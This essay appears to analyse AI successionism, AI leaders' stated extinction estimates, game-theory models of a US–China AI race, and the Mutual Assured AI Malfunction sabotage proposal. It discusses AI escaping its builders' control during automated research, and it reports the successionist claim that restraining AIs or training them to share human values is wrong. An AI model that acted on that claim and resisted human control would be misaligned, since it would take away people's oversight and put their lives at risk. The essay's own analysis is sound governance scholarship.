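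Of these people, only Musk runs a leading AI company. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and the reaction of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, but Musk does not say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

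Estimates of how many people in the industry agree are only impressions. Shapiro calls the camp growing but still small. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she doesn't think the position is common. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have attended at least one gathering of successionists, but this doesn't show that they agreed with the speakers. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks claims that many utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total happiness, imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. He directs the Center for AI Safety and knows the industry well, but he has also advised xAI, which competes with the companies he criticises.

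A much larger group would accept "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours this, with a higher share inside the companies. Williams's contact at the AI company told her that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most.

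Handover may matter more than successionism for plans of mutual restraint, which are meant to preserve human control as well as human life. A developer who supports handover fears extinction as much as anyone, so shared fear could stop them from building an AI they thought would kill people, but it would not stop them from building one they thought was kind.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses an even broader category that includes people who reject successionism but want humans to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, leaving the biological species behind. That category seems too broad for judging who can be deterred, because someone who hopes to live forever as an upload has a great deal to lose if an uncontrolled AI kills everyone first.

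### The successionists' moral case

Successionists start from the idea that moral worth depends on what a being can experience or do, not on its species. Most people accept some of this when they say that cruelty to animals is wrong. AIs might one day surpass humans in whatever gives humans their worth. Shapiro, a former successionist, explains the view's appeal through Tegmark's three stages of life: evolution sets the bodies and behaviour of most organisms, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign themselves completely. Successionists say that if the machines would be wiser and happier than people, preferring people is a prejudice. Some add that it would be wrong to restrain such beings, or even to train them to share human values.

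The weakest step in the successionist argument is the move from creating better beings to losing the existing ones. Parents can hope their children will surpass them without agreeing to die when the children are born, and a universe with room for trillions of AIs presumably has room for several billion humans. A successionist therefore has to show either that humans would be in the way or that their deaths would matter very little. Nobody knows whether the successors would feel anything, and if they didn't, they couldn't enjoy the universe as the humans they replaced could.

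Futurism sees a contradiction in treating humanity as an expendable stepping-stone while assuming that conscious beings ultimately matter. A successionist can answer that consciousness matters, but that beings other than humans can have it. A humanist would reply that nothing has value independent of a point of view, and that people are valuable to one another. Neither side is likely to persuade the other much, because they disagree about where value comes from.

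Faggella would accept only a "worthy" successor. Someone who holds that view has reason to fear an unworthy one, such as an AI that kills everyone and then never does anything interesting. A race between companies that cannot control their own systems seems a poor way to choose a successor. Such a successionist might sincerely support a long pause, although they would want it to end with humanity's replacement and the other parties would not. Harris's developer, who wants only their own logo on the result, would not have this reason to wait.

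### Leaders who state the risk and go ahead

The leaders of the main companies mostly describe extinction as a disaster that might happen. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and said that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. That May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Harris reports that Musk gave Rogan a figure of 20 per cent.

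Staff have given similar figures more recently. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a thread that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He also said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces part of the thread. An Anthropic safety researcher then put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings only days earlier.

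With the illustrative values in the earlier worked example, going ahead stops being worthwhile once the developer puts the chance of catastrophe above about 7 per cent. A developer who says the chance is 10 to 25 per cent and carries on must value success more than the example assumes, dread catastrophe less, or think that holding back would leave most of the danger in place, but we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

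Häggström, who calls guessing at other people's psychology "fraught", suggests four causes: the belief that somebody else will do it anyway, the belief that one's own company should get there first, confidence that one can handle the problem, and commercial pressure. He finds support for the second in how the companies began. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each group wanted to make the race safer but added another competitor to it. These people resemble the anxious racer of the first section much more than Harris's developer who finds comfort in extinction.

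Some critics doubt that the leaders mean what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the company heads who signed the extinction statement thought their systems might soon kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. But a company head who expects a rival to take over the work has a reason to keep the data centres running, however frightened they are. The science writer Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Coxon's statement is better evidence than an executive's interview because he gave up a job to make it, although a thread with 24 million views also brings rewards.

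### Developers who do not believe in the danger

Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers often credited with founding modern AI, has for years dismissed the idea that it might wipe out humanity. Sam Harris, the host of *Making Sense*, said he had "no theory of mind" for well-informed people who have no worries at all. Tristan Harris replied that some of them were lying and building bunkers while promising abundance. He thought others could not let themselves see a danger because their salaries depended on not seeing it.

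Either may be true of particular people, but the history of Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three founders, suggests a simpler explanation. Hinton paid little attention to the danger for most of his career and is now among the most worried. As Sam Harris understands it, progress came much faster than Hinton had expected, so a problem he had thought remote suddenly looked close. Tristan Harris changed his mind in much the same way. At a conference in about 2015, he was annoyed that people were worrying about AI and neglecting social media.

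Both men changed their minds without being threatened, and a threat might well have made them suspicious. But nobody knows how much evidence would persuade the remaining disbelievers, or whether it will come before the catastrophe.

### Risking everyone without asking

Häggström's objection applies to all these developers, whatever their reasons. He imagines a taxi driver who is held up by a rising drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two relatives. Anyone sane would refuse. Altman's decision to release a new model offers far larger benefits but puts far more lives at stake, and nobody can calculate the odds. Unlike the driver, Altman also doesn't ask the people he puts at risk.

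Some risk has to be acceptable, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. In 2023 he put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström won't name his own figure but thinks the present risk is far above it. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, leaving out future generations as an unnecessary complication. He hesitates to rely on this calculation because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small chances by very large harms.

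A 2 per cent limit also offers little protection if each developer applies it separately to each release. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth. The companies together could quickly reach 35 releases while each kept to a limit it considered reasonable.

Nobody has a workable rule for obtaining humanity's consent. Häggström concedes that applying medicine's rule that each patient can refuse treatment would give every person on Earth a veto, and would have stopped most of the engineering that made people rich. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a sick patient needs, because people are dying of diseases superintelligence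 might cure. The comparison has some force, but a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent can go to prison even if the patient recovers.

Even if successionists are right that a universe of blissful AIs would be better than one with humans in it, that would not entitle a few thousand employees of AI companies to decide the matter for everyone else. Governments can forbid people to gamble with other people's lives without first settling where value comes from.

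### From a leader's words to a company's conduct

Most of what AI leaders say about extinction carries little risk for them and commits them to nothing, unlike Castro's letter to Khrushchev. Musk called AI research "summoning the demon" and later started an AI company. He supported a slowdown in September 2026 and published the bootloader post the following month. Nobody could have predicted xAI's conduct from any one of these statements.

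A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what even a careful speaker believes. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a growing consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article quoted Amodei as saying that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and mentioned an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei responded the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Williams does not believe him, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders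 at Anthropic.

Amodei made a more useful point after Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, spoke up for human control. He replied that their companies were selling products that automated tasks in much the same way as his own, according to *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same standard applies to Anthropic. It says that letting its model Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight would be unsafe, and it disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems. These statements are compatible, but an outsider would learn more from how closely people check that code than from what Amodei says about free will.

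A leader who wanted humanity replaced would still need other people's help. Most of the specialists who train frontier models presumably want to live, and they can resign publicly, as Coxon did. Employers can also dismiss employees who want humanity replaced, as xAI reportedly did with one in 2025. Staff are less likely to stop a leader from handing control to AI, since many of them may favour it.

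Boards have a mixed record. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the other directors could hardly overrule him. Investors may discourage caution. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows the opening ceremony. Its new shareholders would not benefit from profits if humanity died out, but those who do not believe in the danger will want the company to keep up with its rivals.

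The state has more power over a company than any of these. Harris himself said in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about survival and control, and so does not want an uncontrollable AI. On that view, the head of DeepSeek could build an AI that ends the world only if the party failed to notice or understand what he was doing.

All these checks are weakest when a founder wants to publish the weights of a finished model, which takes only a few people and a few hours. If the founder has the final say, their private view of human extinction may matter a great deal.

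## Two models of the US–China race: one favours restraint, the other the gamble

Two governments could both dread human extinction, reason carefully about it, and still race to build an AI that each thinks may cause it. This could happen even if neither had a leader like the developer Harris describes, who finds consolation in the outcome. Whether they would race depends largely on what each expects the other to do. Some people who have modelled the contest between the United States and China conclude that restraint serves each country's interest, while others conclude that both countries will gamble and that even a worse catastrophe would not deter them.

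### The stag hunt

Writing for *Just Security*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that independent auditors can check whether companies follow limits on developing and releasing these systems.

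*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) compares the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Any hunter can catch a rabbit alone, but catching a stag takes the whole group. A hunter who expects the others to hunt the stag should join them, and one who expects them to hunt rabbits should hunt rabbits too. In the paper, the stag represents both the profit from trade in AI and the avoidance of mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

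They support the comparison by pointing out that two countries can use the same AI model at once, so one country's gain need not be the other's loss. But a government may still want a lead over its rival even if both can run the same software. A situation is a stag hunt if each side ranks the four possible outcomes in a particular order. The table compares that order with those of two other well-known games, from one country's point of view.

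| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Both hold back | Race alone | Race alone |
| Second | Race alone | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| Third | Both race | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Worst | Hold back alone | Hold back alone | Both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer to hold back together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from this game and finds that the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In chicken, by contrast, two drivers head towards a cliff to see who swerves first, and each wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

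Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put numbers on the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their argument requires it to go to the one that races.) If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. They conclude that an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed a good deal.

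They defend the large gap between 10 and 1 by arguing that the usual case for racing also gives reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would overpower every other military. A rival who believed this might attack the project before it was finished. If the AI escaped control, it could defeat the country that built it. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could seize power at home, undermining the democracy the race was meant to defend.

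This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the assumption, but it shows only that racing is bad. The value of 10 for restraint also depends on both countries liking it. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If restraint means freezing an American lead, Chinese leaders might value it at far less than 10.

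### A country that puts survival first can still gamble

Waltz assumed that states put survival before their other aims. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar whom Katzke and Futerman quote, argued in 2023 that states' failure to eliminate threats to humanity exposed a weakness in Waltz's theory. No state can survive the end of humanity, so states that put survival first ought to eliminate such threats.

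Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may have to choose between two threats to its survival. In their example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. They consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction from a loss of control, so they build, accepting the smaller risk.

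The conclusion depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. Suppose China's project also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. American restraint would then leave a 2 per cent chance of extinction, so anyone who cared only about human survival would hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when he considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Few governments would accept domination by a rival to avoid such a risk.

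### The "suicide region"

A state in that example would still stop if the chance of losing control were high enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which making the catastrophe worse has no effect, and contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff.

Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. The attack costs I to carry out and has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. (Here π is just a probability and has nothing to do with circles.) If the attack fails, retaliation does damage D. Waiting is worth 0, because the fear of retaliation keeps the enemy quiet too. Striking is then worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

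(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1, π = 0.1 and D = 100, the prize has to exceed 910. If D rises to 200, the prize has to exceed 1,810. More destructive weapons make a first strike harder to justify, as in ordinary nuclear deterrence.

Now let two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. V is its value, and π is now the chance that it proves safe. Tan assumes that the first country to deploy takes almost the whole prize, so this country, the leader, expects

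πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other country, the follower, pays nothing and wins nothing. But a catastrophe would harm it as much as it would harm the leader, so the follower expects −(1 − π)D. Subtracting this from the leader's payoff cancels D and leaves πV − I, so leading beats following whenever V is above I/π.

| Value needed, with I = 1 and π = 0.1 | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| To justify a nuclear first strike | 910 | 1,810 |
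| To make deploying AI better than letting the rival do it | 10 | 10 |
| To make deploying AI better than nobody doing it | 910 | 1,810 |

Tan calls the gap between the last two rows the suicide region. If V = 100 and D = 100, for example, the leader expects −81 and the follower expects −90. Both countries would get 0 if neither deployed, yet each tries to be first because it prefers −81 to −90. The region widens as D grows, because the value that would justify the risk rises while the value that triggers the race stays at 10.

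The result does not depend on a 90 per cent chance of disaster, which is far higher than most forecasts. If the AI is 85 per cent likely to be safe, the countries race once its value passes about 1.2, although deploying it is worth the risk only if that value exceeds about 19.

### Why the damage drops out

D disappears because Tan assumes that if one country waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI instead. With π at 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent either way, and the country's choice affects only who wins the prize in the remaining 10 per cent. Its leaders may care about extinction as much as anyone, but nothing they can do alone makes it less likely.

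D stays in the nuclear formula because waiting there means peace. It would drop out there too if a government were sure that its enemy was about to launch and that the war would be just as destructive whoever began it. Equally, if each AI developer could count on the other to wait, the threshold in the AI race would be 910. Tan's contrast therefore depends more on whether the rival waits than on whether the technology is nuclear weapons or AI. Tan accepts that fear of the catastrophe might stop two countries from starting a race, but assumes that the US–China race is already under way.

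That is an assumption about a probability, and a small extension of the model shows how much depends on it. Let r be the chance that the rival will deploy if the other country waits. Waiting is then worth −r(1 − π)D, and the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 10 when the rival is certain to go ahead (r = 1). A one-in-ten chance that the rival will wait (r = 0.9) raises it tenfold, to 100. The threshold is 460 when r is 0.5 and 910 when the rival is certain to wait. D also matters again, since doubling it at r = 0.9 raises the threshold from 100 to 190.

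Tan's arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that catastrophic risk cannot deter a country that is certain its own restraint will change nothing. It does not show that catastrophic risk cannot deter a race.

### What brings the damage back

A joint stop that each side can verify lowers r directly. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that something constrains the other, and that enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

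Tan agrees that monitoring would calm the early part of a race, when inspectors can confirm that neither country is close to finishing. Near the end, monitoring could do harm, because a country that learned its rival was weeks from success might rush out an unsafe system of its own rather than lose everything. Tan therefore wants countries to agree in advance to share the prize. Giving the follower a quarter of the value would only double the threshold, from 10 to 20. To prevent every deployment that would do the two countries more harm than good, the follower's share would have to be almost half, and a country that believes it is ahead is unlikely to offer that.

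The damage also matters when a country's own caution makes a catastrophe less likely, whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. Pausing for safety slows a country down, but one with a long lead may still finish first. If both countries think losing control would do little damage, they race, and if both think it would do enough, each pauses out of self-interest. In between, under some conditions each country will pause only if it trusts the other to, and under others the leading country pauses while the trailing one races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

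They find that the temptation to race is strongest when the countries are level, but an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Both may be right, because when neither side can count on winning, each has more to gain from a truce but also more to gain from breaking it.

Tan also disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what would follow a serious accident short of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues expect a growing fear of losing control to make a moratorium more likely. Tan expects little change, because a greater fear of D does not change the threshold, and notes that competition between the two countries intensified in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But the leaders may not have believed the experts, in which case those years are weak evidence of how frightened leaders behave. An accident could also lower r by persuading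 each government that the other was now frightened enough to stop, even if nobody's estimate of the damage changed.

Fear can even speed up the race if each side considers itself the more careful. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of building a safe AI, as the worried country estimates them. With I = 1 and D = 100, a country that thinks its own AI is more than one percentage point likelier to be safe than its rival's would deploy it even if the AI were worth nothing. With D = 200, half a percentage point would be enough, so in this version of the model the person most afraid of extinction has the strongest reason to hurry. The founders of several AI companies reasoned this way about one another.

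### Whether China is racing

Game theory cannot determine how close r is to 1, because that depends on facts about China and the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the race Tan takes for granted has begun. They see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has the secrecy or tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

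Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's ambitions are not its government's, but Chinese leaders could recognise that about American companies and still worry. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official who believed him would put r close to 1.

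Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could therefore start one. They name three risks of a race: the United States might lose, it might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of what they built. Only the last is new, and they think any analysis that leaves it out is badly incomplete. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would provoke an attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over computers that looked harmless. But leaders who dismissed superintelligence would also fail to take precautions.

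### When one side does not fear the catastrophe

Suppose one of the two governments is indifferent to human extinction. In the stag hunt, racing alone was worth only 2 because of its dangers, so this government might value it at 15. It then prefers to race whether its rival holds back (15 rather than 10) or races (1 rather than 0). The other government still likes mutual restraint best but can no longer have it. If it knows its rival's preferences, it will race too, since racing gets it 1 and holding back gets it 0.

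Some of the dangers in Katzke and Futerman's argument remain, however. A government that cared nothing for humanity could still fear an attack on its data centres, a coup by the people in charge of its AI, or an AI that took power away from it. These fears could bring the 15 back below 10, and mutual restraint would then survive. A ruling party that cares above all about staying in power may be easier to restrain than a scientist who would be proud to have built humanity's replacement.

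Tan leaves unequal fears of catastrophe for later work. When the rival is certain to go ahead, though, each country's own D cancels from its own comparison, so indifference to catastrophe doesn't change its choice. With V = 100, a country that dreads extinction chooses −81 over −90 and an indifferent one chooses 9 over 0, so both gain 9 by going first. Since both kinds of country would race, we can infer very little about whether AI developers accept extinction from the fact that they race.

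The two countries would respond differently to a verified offer to stop. If waiting now means that nobody deploys, the country that dreads extinction compares −81 for carrying on with 0 for stopping, and stops. The indifferent country compares 9 with 0 and carries on. A joint stop can therefore work when both countries dread extinction, but it fails if one of them is indifferent.

An indifferent country may still care about money, and one of Tan's remedies relies on that. Anyone who wants to deploy an AI would first give a large deposit to an independent custodian, and would lose it if they deployed without a safety certificate. They would have to pay in advance because nobody could collect damages after an extinction. With V = 100, losing a deposit of just over 9 would cancel the gain from going first for both the indifferent country and the frightened one. Preventing every harmful deployment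 would take a far larger deposit, which Tan puts at twice D, and Tan admits that no company or government could pay it if D meant global ruin. Smaller deposits might deter companies, but no authority could make the United States or China pay one.

Sharing the prize restrains an indifferent country less than one that dreads extinction. If the follower gets half the prize, neither country has a reason to hurry, but an indifferent country will still deploy an AI worth more than 20 if the other does not deploy. A country that dreads extinction would wait until the AI was worth more than 1,800.

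### When each side only suspects the other

Governments will rarely know whether a rival is indifferent to catastrophe, just as American officials did not know whether Mao was. In the stag hunt with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a careful government that expected any careful rival to hold back would do the same, unless it thought its rival was at least 89 per cent likely to be indifferent.

That comfortable margin depends on the numbers they chose. If the order of preferences stays the same but mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 8, mutual racing 5 and holding back alone 0, holding back is better only if the rival is more than 71 per cent likely to do the same. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is indifferent, but is certain that a careful rival would hold back, will still hold back.

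But a careful rival has the same worry. Suppose each government sees a 15 per cent chance that a careful rival will race out of suspicion. With an 80 per cent chance that the rival is careful, the chance of restraint falls to 80 per cent of 85 per cent, or 68 per cent, and both governments race. Neither accepts catastrophe or has misjudged the other very badly. They race because each thinks the other may be indifferent to catastrophe, or may suspect it of indifference. The suspicion caused by a small minority of real successionists, or by a few careless remarks from prominent people, could therefore do more harm than anything those people build.

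In Tan's race, suspicion raises r. It can also lower the rival's apparent chance of building a safe AI, since a government that doesn't mind extinction has little reason to spend money preventing it. When the rival was 90 per cent likely to go ahead, the threshold was 100. It falls to 55 if the careful country also thinks that the rival's AI would have only a 5 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 10 per cent for its own.

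Katzke and Futerman hope that governments can settle such doubts by showing each other that they are reliably rational. That isn't enough, because a rational actor, as deterrence theorists define it, can prefer anything, including the end of the world. A government also has to show that it considers the catastrophe worse than losing the advantage it would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman assume in their model that states put survival first, but a suspicious rival doubts this.

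Whether a government has reason to dispel the suspicion that it is reckless depends on the game. In chicken, a driver who seems not to care about the cliff wins, because the other driver swerves. A country facing a rival with Compton's preferences could gain by seeming reckless, since the rival would rather submit than add to the risk of extinction. In a stag hunt, seeming reckless backfires, because the rival stops holding back. Leaders who are unsure which game they are playing may still try to seem reckless.

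Even if Washington and Beijing could fully reassure each other, other developers would still pose a risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each project had an independent 1 per cent chance of going ahead recklessly, there would be about a 52 per cent chance that at least one did. Most of those projects probably never had the resources to succeed, so the number of dangerous actors is much smaller as long as the work requires huge data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to remove that barrier eventually.

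They also suggest sharing safety research, which needs very little trust. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away whatever it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In Tan's model, sharing safety research reduces the saviour premium by raising the rival's chance of building a safe AI. This would help even if the race continued, provided the rival cared enough to use the research.

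## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: restraint through the threat of sabotage

Sharing the results of safety research with a rival helps only if the rival wants to be careful. The threat of sabotage might restrain a careless rival too. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state trying to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

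### Who would sabotage whom

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* breaks the argument into four steps. The only country with superintelligence could overpower every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. China would rather risk war than let the United States do that. The United States would rather slow down than fight China. Both therefore hold back. The same reasoning applies if China is ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American lead.

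Ordinary AI development could continue under this arrangement. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) draw the line there in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* because a country that began a recursion with a small lead might finish with an overwhelming one, and because people would supervise so little of the work that the AI might escape everyone's control. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case.

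The possible responses escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss their red lines in advance, tie their threats to specific security interests, and accept inspections. More unusually, they want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a step towards war. Each side would then remain able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

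### Deterrence for states, denial for terrorists

Sabotage is only one part of the strategy. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists two others: competitiveness, which means not falling behind other countries in AI, and nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from people who might use them for terrorism. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that AI could help terrorists mount attacks "once within the exclusive domain of great powers", such as those using biological weapons. They therefore relied on deterrence to restrain states, and on denying the means of attack to groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

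A company whose founder would accept human extinction is neither a state nor a terrorist group. It can buy its chips legally, so rules that keep chips from terrorists would not stop it. If MAIM is to restrain such a company, the threat of sabotage has to deter either the founder or the government that hosts the company.

### Drawing a line that a rival can see

MIRI's essay of April 2025, by David Abecassis, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

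1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The target believes the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes the deterrer is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target would gain.
7. The target responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

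Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's biggest weakness. Fully automated research comes very late in the process, so if recursive self-improvement moved quickly, rivals might have no time to react. Developers can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Anthropic already relies on Claude for most of its new code, and it is hard to say how close that is to the line. An earlier line would cover a lot of ordinary work, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers themselves cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to find out through spies.

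Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as a way to demand them. Abecassis points out that this is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish rivals for crossing a line if it cannot detect when they cross it, and it needs inspections to detect that. It could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but other states would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

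According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a state that cannot see its rivals' AI work clearly might miss the advance that mattered, or might sabotage a rival that was doing nothing unusual. Needless sabotage would also weaken deterrence later, because a country has little reason to comply if it expects sabotage whatever it does, as Iran's leaders came to in 2026.

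Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

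The comparison is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about what would provoke a response weakens deterrence more than uncertainty about the response itself. Anyone who shuts down another country's power grid knows that this is a hostile act, even if the punishment is uncertain, but a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month may not realise that a foreign government sees this as preparation for an attack.

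### Whether sabotage would work, and whether anyone would dare

AI projects have weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. But Abecassis doubts that attacks on these targets would do more than slow a project down. Developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects continue at a slower pace. These few games show only that people who have thought about the problem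 find this outcome plausible.

A larger attack would be harder to contain. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the MAIM threat lacks credibility. Mazarr later said that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also become harder. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect companies to use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. If this made covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, missiles would be the only remaining option. They also note that chips and training methods would keep improving during the truce, until developers no longer needed huge data centres to build AI more advanced than what existed when the truce began.

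Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off superintelligence for some years, until states could agree on something more stable. By that standard, sabotage that only delays a project is still useful. But it is a weak threat, because a target that expects only a delay has less reason to stop.

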